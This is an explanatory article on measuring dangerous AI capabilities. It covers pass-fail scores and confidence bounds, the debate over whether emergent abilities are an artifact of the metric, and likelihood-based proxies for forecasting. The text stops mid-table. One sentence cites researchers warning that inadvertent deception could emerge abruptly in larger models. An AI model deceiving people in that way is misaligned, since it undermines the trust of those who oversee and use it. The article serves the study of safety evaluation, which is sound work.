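# Graded metrics that show an AI capability growing before it passes a test

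## Why a pass-fail score can hide a growing capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or developing a biological weapon. It differs from an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, because a perfectly obedient model can still help a malicious user. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the danger as how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, given the actor's existing skills, money and equipment.

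Many of these tests give a pass-fail score, which is one if the model completes the whole task and zero otherwise. The score is easy to explain and hard to dispute, but it can hide progress while models are still failing. A model that would succeed once in ten thousand attempts and one that would succeed once in a hundred will usually both score zero on a test of ordinary size, so a hundredfold improvement can leave the score unchanged.

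### Thresholds, and why developers want notice

AI companies run these tests because they have tied decisions to the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that most of them set capability thresholds, which are levels at which a model would pose severe risk unless the company adds strong new protections. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets these levels by tracing the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifying the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company cannot deploy a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

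Governments rely on the same tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that regulators have begun to treat safety evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight. CSIS wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to coordinate tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a given model.

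Safeguards take time to build, and companies test at intervals, so a model can cross a threshold between tests. Google DeepMind (2024) therefore promised to test often enough to have "notice before that threshold is reached", and Google's current framework adds alert levels below the critical ones. The notice can be short. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it reported in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, which mostly dates from 2023, between the two announcements.

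### What lies behind a score

Every pass-fail score is a rough estimate of a success probability, the chance that one attempt by a given model, in a given setup, completes the task. A model that would solve a practice hacking challenge in 30 of 1,000 attempts has a 3% success probability on it. Evaluators can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it from a limited number of attempts.

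The setup includes the harness, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A simple harness runs the commands a model types on a computer and returns the output. The setup also includes elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computation that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. For example, evaluators might let a model work on a problem for ten hours instead of ten minutes. Kaur points out that a measured rate depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method, so evaluators can change the number without changing the model. Google tries to test with tools and computation like those that outsiders will probably add later, because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than Google puts into measuring it.

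A score of zero can come from a weak model, a poor harness, too little elicitation or too few attempts, and running more attempts will fix only the last of these.

A milestone is a defined intermediate result on the way to completing a task. If the task is to retrieve a file from a protected practice server, logging in to that server is a milestone. A model that logs in but fails to retrieve the file gets the same pass-fail score as one that never logs in.

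### Zero successes in 20 attempts

A test's resolution is the smallest difference in success probability it can detect. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) puts it at one divided by the number of test items, so the score on a 20-item test moves in steps of 5 percentage points. In practice, chance variation in the results makes the smallest detectable difference larger than that.

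Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success probability that a row of failures leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set that expression equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 20 of its attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence. If it fails all 50 of 50 attempts, the upper limit is 5.8%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, gives these figures for the failure rate of machines that never failed in their trials, and the arithmetic is the same with failure and success swapped. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates the limit.

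A score of zero out of 20 means the true success rate is probably no more than about 14%. This is weak reassurance, because an attacker who succeeds 14% of the time and can keep trying needs about seven attempts on average.

The same formula gives the chance that a test shows nothing at all:

| True success probability | Chance of zero successes in 20 attempts | Chance of zero successes in 300 attempts |
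|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 74.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 35.8% | below 0.1% |
| 10% | 12.2% | below 0.1% |

Suppose one model succeeds at a task 0.1% of the time and its successor succeeds 1% of the time. If evaluators give each model 20 attempts, there is an 80% chance that both score zero and the results don't show the tenfold rise. Even a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all 20 attempts about one time in eight.

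Kaur measures how much a score of zero should change someone's mind by dividing the chance of that result under the worse hypothesis by its chance under the better one. For 20 failures, with a 1% success rate as the worse hypothesis and 0.1% as the better, the ratio is 0.83. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should afterwards put about 45% on the worse one, only slightly less than the 50% they started with.

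Kaur's preprint is about harmful outputs on safety benchmarks, and its conclusions are less pessimistic than this example. A few hundred attempts can give strong evidence that an event isn't fairly common. For instance, 299 attempts without a success are enough to reject a rate of 1% at the usual 5% significance level. Lower rates take more attempts to reject. A rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000, which is easy for short questions but probably impractical for a task that takes a model days.

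Published scores of zero are often harder to interpret than the textbook case. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares developers' counting methods. One OpenAI result covers repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counts challenges, with 30 attempts allowed on each. In a Gemini report, a challenge counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, with 5 to 30 attempts depending on its complexity. By the formula above, zero successes in 30 attempts is consistent with a success probability of up to 9.5% on that challenge, and zero in 5 with up to 45%. A "0%" reported without the number of attempts may also be a small positive rate that the developer rounded down.

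### Emergent abilities

Poor resolution would be less worrying if capabilities grew at a steady, predictable pace, but research on language models in 2022 cast doubt on whether they do. Readers need three terms to understand that research.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "unlocked" might be split into "un" and "locked". The log-likelihood of a text is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to it. If a correct answer has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2, the whole answer has a probability of 0.1 and a log-likelihood of −2.3 (using natural logarithms). Loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token, here 1.15, and a lower loss means better prediction.

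Researchers already knew that loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers train larger models on more data, but performance on individual tasks did not always improve as smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) recounts an example from Ganguli and colleagues in which a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) was right 1% of the time on three-digit addition, one with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks that Srivastava and colleagues presented in 2022, has a "linearity" score to identify tasks on which models improve steadily with size and a "breakthroughness" score to identify tasks on which they suddenly start to succeed. Figure-of-speech detection, identifying chemical elements and a modified form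 of arithmetic all ranked high for breakthroughness.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later work uses. An emergent ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph, performance stays near random guessing up to some critical scale, then rises well above it. Two of its authors went through 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand to decide which ones fitted the definition, and conceded that "near-random" is partly a matter of judgement.

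The Word in Context benchmark shows how a flat score can mislead. It tests whether a model understands how a word's meaning depends on the words around it. GPT-3 did no better than chance in the one-example version, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the model's design or its training objective, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google later scaled PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, to 540 billion parameters, and that was enough to beat chance.

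Wei and colleagues warned that "emergent risks", including inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content, could appear in the same way. They argued by analogy, since their examples were mostly arithmetic, language puzzles and exam questions. Still, if a model can go from failing at addition to doing it competently within one step up in size, a developer can't assume from repeated zeros on a hacking test that the next larger model will also fail. Schaeffer and colleagues later argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. If so, the growth would be easier to predict.

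### Finer measurement and substitute measurement

Evaluators who want to see a rise sooner can measure the same success more finely or measure something else that should change earlier.

Finer measurement mostly means making more attempts, or checking whether at least one of many attempts succeeds. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for arithmetic by generating extra test questions for the GPT-3 family, and found that every model, including the smallest, had above-chance accuracy. This approach keeps the same target, so nobody has to argue about whether the number is relevant. However, it requires about ten times as many attempts for every tenfold drop in the success probability.

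Substitute measurement gets more information from each attempt by using likelihoods, milestones or graded scores, which can fall between failure and full success. These measures have to record new information because, as Kaur notes, relabelling or reformatting a result cannot add evidence that the result did not contain. Converting 20 recorded failures into a score out of 100 adds nothing, but recording how far each attempt got, or what probability the model gave to the correct answer, might add a lot. If two models both fail all 20 attempts at the server task, but one logs in twice and the other 15 times, the second is clearly better at logging in. Whether it is any closer to retrieving the file depends on the later steps, which the login milestone does not measure.

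Wei and colleagues found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answers improved with scale even among small models whose ordinary scores were close to chance. But the loss curves did not let them predict the scale at which those scores would rise sharply, and on three tasks that they scored with partial-credit metrics, the jump remained.

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome doctors care about, as a blood reading may stand in for survival. Kaur borrows the condition that a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest. For AI tests, this means showing that milestones or likelihoods in earlier models predict full success in later ones, on similar tasks and with comparable elicitation.

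In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so the two-token answer above has a perplexity of about 3.2, as if the model were choosing among roughly three equally likely options for each token. OpenAI calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time, but outsiders cannot check them because they rest on the company's internal code.

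## How steady improvement can look like a sudden jump

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many emergent jumps come from the choice of metric. They proposed that the models had been improving steadily and that the scoring hid it. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### From falling loss to a sharp rise

The argument starts with loss, which falls smoothly as models get bigger. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that it follows a power law, so that multiplying a model's size by ten always divides its loss by the same number. For a model with *N* parameters:

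loss = (*N*/*c*)^α

Here *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. The exact formula isn't essential, and they use it mainly as an illustration.

Reversing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of the correct token:

*p* = exp(−loss)

As loss falls towards zero, *p* climbs smoothly towards one. Now suppose the researcher scores answers by exact match, which gives one point if every token is correct and zero otherwise. If the answer has *L* tokens and the model's errors are independent of each other, then:

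chance of an exact match ≈ *p*^*L*

The table works this out for an answer of 30 tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 30 are right | Chance of zero successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 6 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 3 | 4% | 42% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 21% | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 74% | below 0.1% |

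Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of wrong tokens, but a 20-attempt test has a good chance of missing the improvement. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the success rate on the test from about one in five to about three in four.

Under these assumptions, when the loss halves, the success probability rises to its square root. Suppose that the loss halves with every tenfold increase in model size, and that a small model succeeds 0.12% of the time. The next three models, each ten times bigger than the last, would succeed about 3.5%, 19% and 43% of the time. On a graph, the ability seems to appear suddenly, even though the same smooth formula produced every point.

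The jump looks even sharper when the test is too coarse to detect small improvements, or when a model family includes too few large models to show the scores in between.

### Edit distance and the Brier score

If exact match causes the jump, a score that gives credit for nearly correct answers should remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues used token edit distance, the smallest number of single-token additions, deletions or replacements that turns the model's answer into the correct one. If the correct answer is 4913 and each digit is a token, 4813 has a distance of 1 and 481 has a distance of 2.

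If we ignore extra and missing tokens, the expected edit distance is *L*(1 − *p*), which gives the "wrong tokens" column in the table. Exact match multiplies the token probabilities, while edit distance adds up the errors. Each increase in *p* therefore reduces the expected distance by *L* times that increase, however weak the model is.

Multiple-choice questions produce jumps in another way, since the model only has to pick one option. The model usually scores 1 if it gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is a continuous alternative. For a question with two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct one, so lower is better.

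Suppose four successive models assign probabilities of 0.30, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51 to the correct answer to a two-option question. Their grades are 0, 0, 0 and 1, although the probability rises much less in the last step than in the first. Their Brier scores are 0.49, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24. With more than two options, the grade is harder to predict because it also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

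### What the experiments found

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They showed each model two worked examples, then asked it to multiply a pair of two-digit numbers or add a pair of four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped suddenly as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same answers by edit distance, the scores improved steadily.

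As answers got longer, exact match fell roughly geometrically, as *p*^*L* predicts, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. This is good evidence that the metric shaped these particular curves, because the models and their answers were the same under both metrics. But four models are a small sample for judging whether a curve is smooth, especially since the largest is 26 times the size of the next and there is no data for the sizes in between.

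For other model families, the researchers had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench. They gave each combination of task, metric and model family an "emergence score", which is the gap between the best and worst results divided by the typical change from one model size to the next. The score is higher when performance stays flat and then leaps than when it climbs in equal steps. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match.

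Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that a real jump should show up under any sensible metric. But the finding that 92% of jumps appeared under two metrics is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the benchmark's tasks those metrics score. If they score most of the tasks, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps could be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper's estimate is about a million), and a few would probably show a jump by chance.

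The next test avoids the base-rate problem. BIG-Bench includes outputs from LaMDA, a family of Google language models. The researchers used the Brier score to rescore the tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grades had jumped, and the jumps disappeared.

Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and the rebuilding error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, a sharp jump appeared. Networks that classified handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but finding out whether it created a particular jump requires rescoring the same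 results with another metric.

### Token errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false and in an appendix that real models don't have a constant error rate.

A language model writes one token at a time, so when it samples from its own probabilities, its chance of writing a particular 30-token answer is exactly the product of 30 probabilities, each of which takes the earlier tokens into account. The formula is inaccurate because it replaces all of those probabilities, on every question, with a single average. Suppose a model gets 99% of the tokens right on half the questions and 81% on the other half. Its average is 90%, for which the formula gives a 4% success rate. The model would actually succeed on about 37% of the questions, nearly all of them easy ones.

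Arithmetic errors in real models follow patterns like this. *Tokenization counts* (2024) tested addition with digits grouped into tokens from the left or from the right. The direction made little difference when the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added. When the answer was longer than both, accuracy with left-to-right grouping dropped to 8.25%. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that GPT-5 did significantly better on long numbers whose length was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits. If errors were independent, accuracy would fall steadily as the numbers got longer.

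*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes the broader objection that errors aren't spread evenly across tokens, because most of the difficulty lies in a few key ones. If every token had a separate 1% chance of being wrong, a model would get a 100-token text entirely right only 37% of the time and would almost always make a mistake in longer texts, yet language models routinely write several coherent pages. Suppose only 5 of the 30 tokens in an answer are hard, and the model gets each of those right 90% of the time and the rest right every time. It then succeeds 59% of the time, compared with 4% if all 30 were equally hard.

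So the exponent should be closer to the number of hard decisions than to the length of the answer, and that number is usually unknown. The general idea that a gradual change can have an abrupt result is more robust than the formula. It still holds in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), where errors can be correlated and small internal errors build up until they cross a threshold and the model writes a wrong token.

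### Explaining a jump and forecasting one

Schaeffer and colleagues applied their smooth metrics to jumps that other researchers had already found. To forecast a jump, they would have had to measure only the smaller models, extend the trend to a larger one, convert that prediction into an exact-match score and publish it before anyone tested the larger model.

Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, made this one of his main complaints in a 2023 reply, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the score that people care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which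 metrics will show a jump, or when. She said the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense.

Forecasting is hard because, under this formula, a small error in predicted per-token accuracy can become a large error in the predicted success rate. If a developer predicts that the next model will get 93% of its tokens right and it gets 97%, the predicted success rate for a 30-token answer is 11% and the actual rate is 40%.

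Wei also considered the objection that the curve would look smooth if developers trained models of every size in between. He replied that scores would still be flat below some size, and that nobody could extrapolate from the flat part to the rise. This reply seems weaker to the extent that the flat part is an illusion. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models more arithmetic questions, they found a slope to extrapolate from where the scores had looked flat.

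In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) agree that a test can be too coarse to detect very rare successes, so they sample a model's answers up to 100,000 times. They reject the argument that the jump comes from the choice of metric, because a smooth alternative score does not explain why exact match, the score they care about, suddenly rises.

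That objection is a little unfair, since *p*^*L* explains exactly that. But Hu and colleagues also show mathematically that there is a limit to what it can explain. The simple formula assumes that all parts of a task improve at the same speed. If they don't, the easy steps drive the early growth and the hardest step slows the later growth, so success on the whole task rises more slowly than a forecast from small models would suggest. For a safety test, this is a fairly tolerable error because the warning comes too early. However, they also found tasks on which success rose faster than the formula allows, which having many steps can't explain.

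### When only the whole task counts

Wei's other main reply is that all-or-nothing scoring is right for many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit is weak evidence of whether the model can add, and any rule for awarding it is arbitrary.

Graded metrics can be arbitrary. Quanta Magazine gives the example of 100 + 278, where 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. The correct answer is 378. Edit distance scores 376 and 978 equally because each has one wrong digit, even though 376 is off by 2 and 978 is off by 600.

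If an attack needs 30 steps and a model can do only 29, the attack fails unless someone else supplies the missing step. When success on the whole task jumps from 4% to 74%, the danger jumps too, even if the error rate on each step fell gradually. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post adds that people often don't know how to break a difficult task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. A developer in that position has no list of steps to measure.

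In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) makes a philosophical version of the objection, arguing that changing the metric doesn't change whether a model has acquired an ability. He thinks it would be unfortunate if the steepness of a curve decided whether the ability counts as emergent.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Schaeffer and colleagues deny that these curves show a sudden change inside the models, but they don't dispute that large models can do things small ones can't. They also concede that the best metric arguably depends on what people want, and they advise anyone who prefers an all-or-nothing score to collect much more data. Wei cares whether anyone can predict the useful score, which a safety evaluator also needs to know.

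### How far the result reaches

Schaeffer and colleagues weakened their claim between versions of the paper. In the May 2023 preprint, they wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published that December, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and accepted that others might be genuinely abrupt.

Schaeffer was bolder in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, where he said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." His experiments don't establish that. They cover short arithmetic problems, multiple-choice questions and small image models, all with known correct answers. None resembles a long hacking task with many possible routes to success, and the researchers had no access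 to several of the private models with reported jumps.

For safety, the result supports only the claim that a finer measurement would have revealed some jumps earlier. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that some jumps remain even with continuous metrics. More recent work supports this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token itself.

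Even a smooth curve can leave little time to react, because developers scale up their models in large steps. Google's PaLM models, for example, had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. In the earlier example, where loss halves with each tenfold increase in size, one such increase raises the success rate from 3.5% to 19%. The smaller model would have about an even chance of recording no successes in 20 attempts, and the next model tested would succeed about one time in five.

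## Measuring the likelihood of a correct answer

Evaluators who can see a model's token probabilities can show the model a correct answer and measure how likely it was to write that answer itself, even if it has never answered correctly.

### Reading off the probabilities

The evaluator starts with a question and a reference solution, which is a correct answer or an expert-written solution. The evaluator joins the two into one text and runs the model over it once. At each position, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. For each token in the reference solution, the evaluator takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, then averages these logarithms to get the score. The question provides context but doesn't count towards the score.

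Measuring the likelihood of a correct answer is fast because the model doesn't have to generate any text. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, by Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), each evaluation took less than five minutes, while generating answers to a 100-problem benchmark took about two hours.

For a reference solution of *T* tokens, to which the model gives the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on:

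log-likelihood per token = (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_T) / *T*

The average log-likelihood per token is the loss with its sign reversed. It is comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way. Suppose the answer is "unlocked". One model splits it into "un" and "locked" and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Another model has a single token for the whole word and gives it 0.1. Both models give the word a 10% chance, but their log-likelihoods per token are −1.15 and −2.3, so the second model looks much worse.

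Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the model. An English letter normally takes up one byte.

bits per byte = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*_T) / number of bytes

"Unlocked" has eight bytes, so both models score 0.42. Lower scores are better. Evaluators can use this measure to compare models that split text into tokens differently, if every model scores the same text after the same prompt. A score on one text is a poor guide to the score on another, because some texts are harder to predict.

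For a multiple-choice question, evaluators often calculate how much of the probability on the listed options goes to the correct one:

choice-normalised probability = *p*(correct option) / sum of *p* over all options

The correct option's share of the probability a model gives to all the options can be compared between models that see identical options. A model that can't tell the options apart scores 25% when there are four and 50% when there are two. Longer options also tend to get lower probabilities because they contain more tokens. Evaluators often correct for length before comparing the options, and they need to apply the same correction to every model.

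### From likelihood to accuracy

The accuracy score on a multiple-choice test is calculated from these same probabilities, but the calculation loses much of the information in them. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where that information is lost. They tested five model families, with models of up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and the computation used in training, where 1 is a perfect match.

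On ARC Challenge, a set of science exam questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities did not change this share, because it kept the models in the same order. Normalising the probabilities over the answer choices cut the share to about 40%, and grading each answer as right or wrong cut it further. The metrics ranked in the same order in at least 82% of comparisons across benchmarks, model families and statistics.

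The damage comes from the wrong answers. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% and spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong options, it gets the question right. If it puts the whole 60% on one wrong option, it gets the question wrong. A forecast of the grade therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option as well. This invented example shows a larger model getting a question wrong after doubling its probability for the right answer:

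| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Choice-normalised probability | 56% | 36% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Grade | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score, here summed over all four options, also gets worse. It uses the choice-normalised probabilities, so it can't recover the information that normalising removed. This complicates the 2023 mirage paper, in which using the Brier score removed the jumps in LaMDA's results, because a curve without jumps can still be a poor guide to the next model's score.

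Averaging over many questions doesn't reliably fix this, because probability can shift from one wrong option to another and change the grade on one question without an opposite change on another question to cancel it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which might make the wrong ones predictable. But they didn't try to forecast the probability on the wrong options, which varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the correct one.

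The log-likelihood of the correct answer follows training computation most closely, but it is not necessarily the best measure of knowledge. If the wrong options also become more likely, part of the rise is probably just the model's growing familiarity with the subject and its vocabulary.

### Predicting large models from small ones

Some of the best evidence on likelihood measures comes from developers' attempts to choose training data using small models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models' results correctly predicted which dataset gave the more accurate 1-billion-parameter model. Guessing would be right half the time.

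They compared accuracy with four likelihood measures:

- the probability of the correct answer
- the choice-normalised probability
- the margin between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one
- the total probability of all the options, right and wrong

On five benchmarks, likelihood measures from small models could be used to identify the better dataset for training a large model more than 80% of the time, with 0.01% of the large model's training computation. On two coding benchmarks, the small models' accuracy was almost useless for choosing a dataset, but the probability they gave to the correct answer led to the right choice about 80% of the time.

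The total probability of all the answer options did about as well as the probability of the correct answer, even though it includes the wrong options. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect exposure to the subject. That is useful for choosing data, but a safety evaluator would want to know whether a model can tell a method that works from one that looks plausible but fails.

Accuracy tended to be a better predictor than likelihood once the small experiments used more than about a tenth of the target's computation. On two mathematics benchmarks, no measure on the small models predicted the large models' accuracy. The small models did predict the large models' likelihoods on those benchmarks, so the failure may have been because 1-billion-parameter models solve too few of the problems for their accuracy to be informative.

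### Choosing the reference text

The same formula can give a strong signal or none, depending on the text it scores. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, compared scoring the answers supplied with six benchmarks to scoring reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions written by a much stronger model. They measured a 1-billion-parameter model at successive points in its training and checked how well each measure matched the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of the same data. The table gives the share of the variation in the large model's accuracy that a fitted curve explains.

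| Benchmark | Small model's accuracy | Likelihood of the supplied answer | Likelihood of the reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (science) | 20% | 17% | 95% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 67% | 14% | 89% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40% | 85% | 95% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 13% | 86% | 86% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 26% | 69% | 66% |
| Average of all six benchmarks | 30% | 49% | 87% |

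Koh and colleagues think reasoning traces work better because they resemble the continuous prose models see in training. Stock phrases such as "Final Answer:" made the signal worse. These fits somewhat overstate the relationship, since each uses at most 15 points from one training run, and any two quantities that rise steadily during training will match well. Still, the supplied answers failed the same test on several benchmarks.

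Their full method, rBridge, also gives more weight to tokens that the stronger model was confident about:

weighted loss of a token = −ln *p*(token) × average confidence of the stronger model over the token's letters

Working letter by letter allows the two models to split the text into different tokens. rBridge then rescales the weights so that differences between tokens count for more. The weighting raised the average in the table only from 86.7% to 87.4%, so most of the gain came from the choice of text. On the DataDecide datasets, rBridge ranked 80.8% of pairs correctly using models with under 100 million parameters, but this result covers only two fairly easy benchmarks.

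### Eighty statistics along an expert's solution

Comparing finished models from different developers is harder than choosing between datasets. Patel and colleagues attempted this with 18 reasoning models from six families, ranging from 600 million to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model on the text of expert solutions to six sets of hard problems in competition mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge.

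At every token, the researchers recorded ten statistics, including the loss, whether the expert's token was among the model's top one, two, three or five guesses, how uncertain the model was, and how confident it was when its first guess was wrong. They averaged each statistic in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model was uncertain, which produced 80 measures per model and task.

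They then fitted a formula combining all 80 to the accuracy scores on four of the benchmarks, and used it to rank the models on the other two. They repeated this for every choice of two benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was exactly right, and 0 means it was no better than chance.

| Measure | Mean rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| rBridge, as Patel and colleagues reproduced it | 0.33 |
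| Loss on ordinary web text | 0.36 |
| Best single statistic, chosen on the other benchmarks | 0.54 |
| Combination of three statistics | 0.78 |
| Combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

Expert text alone wasn't enough. On one benchmark, plain loss on the expert solutions ranked the models even worse than loss on web text did. The statistic the procedure chose most often was whether the model's first guess matched the expert's token, with extra weight on rare tokens. Common words like "the" do little to distinguish the models because nearly every model can predict them.

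The poor result for rBridge isn't necessarily a contradiction, because Koh and colleagues followed models through a single training run, while Patel and colleagues compared models with different data, designs and later training. A developer tracking successive versions of its own model can probably learn more from likelihood than a regulator comparing models from several companies.

The 0.81 correlation depends on fitting the formula to accuracy scores from other tasks. When Patel and colleagues fitted it on only one benchmark, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.70. For a dangerous capability, evaluators would have to fit the formula on harmless tasks that models can already do and hope that it also works for the dangerous one. The "experts" were three AI models, and the researchers did not remove their wrong solutions. One of the three was a Qwen3 model, and half the models being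 ranked were also built from Qwen3 models, so some of the agreement may come from similarities between related models. A correct ranking also doesn't show whether the top model succeeds 10% of the time or 0.001%, and turning likelihoods into success rates requires a separate forecast.

### How the format of a question changes the result

A model can appear to know a fact when asked in one way but not in another. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, at 105 points during the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They put each fact into six formats with ten wordings each. They counted a fact as known in a format if the model gave the first token of the correct answer an average probability above 0.6, after adjusting for guessing. They counted the model as competent in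 a format once it knew a quarter of the facts in that format.

| Format | Training step at which the model became competent |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 |
| Filling in a blank | 70,000 |
| Answering an open question | 85,000 |
| Choosing the correct option out of four | 99,000 |
| Choosing the incorrect option out of two | 868,000 |
| Judging a statement true or false | After the main training run, in a later stage for long texts |

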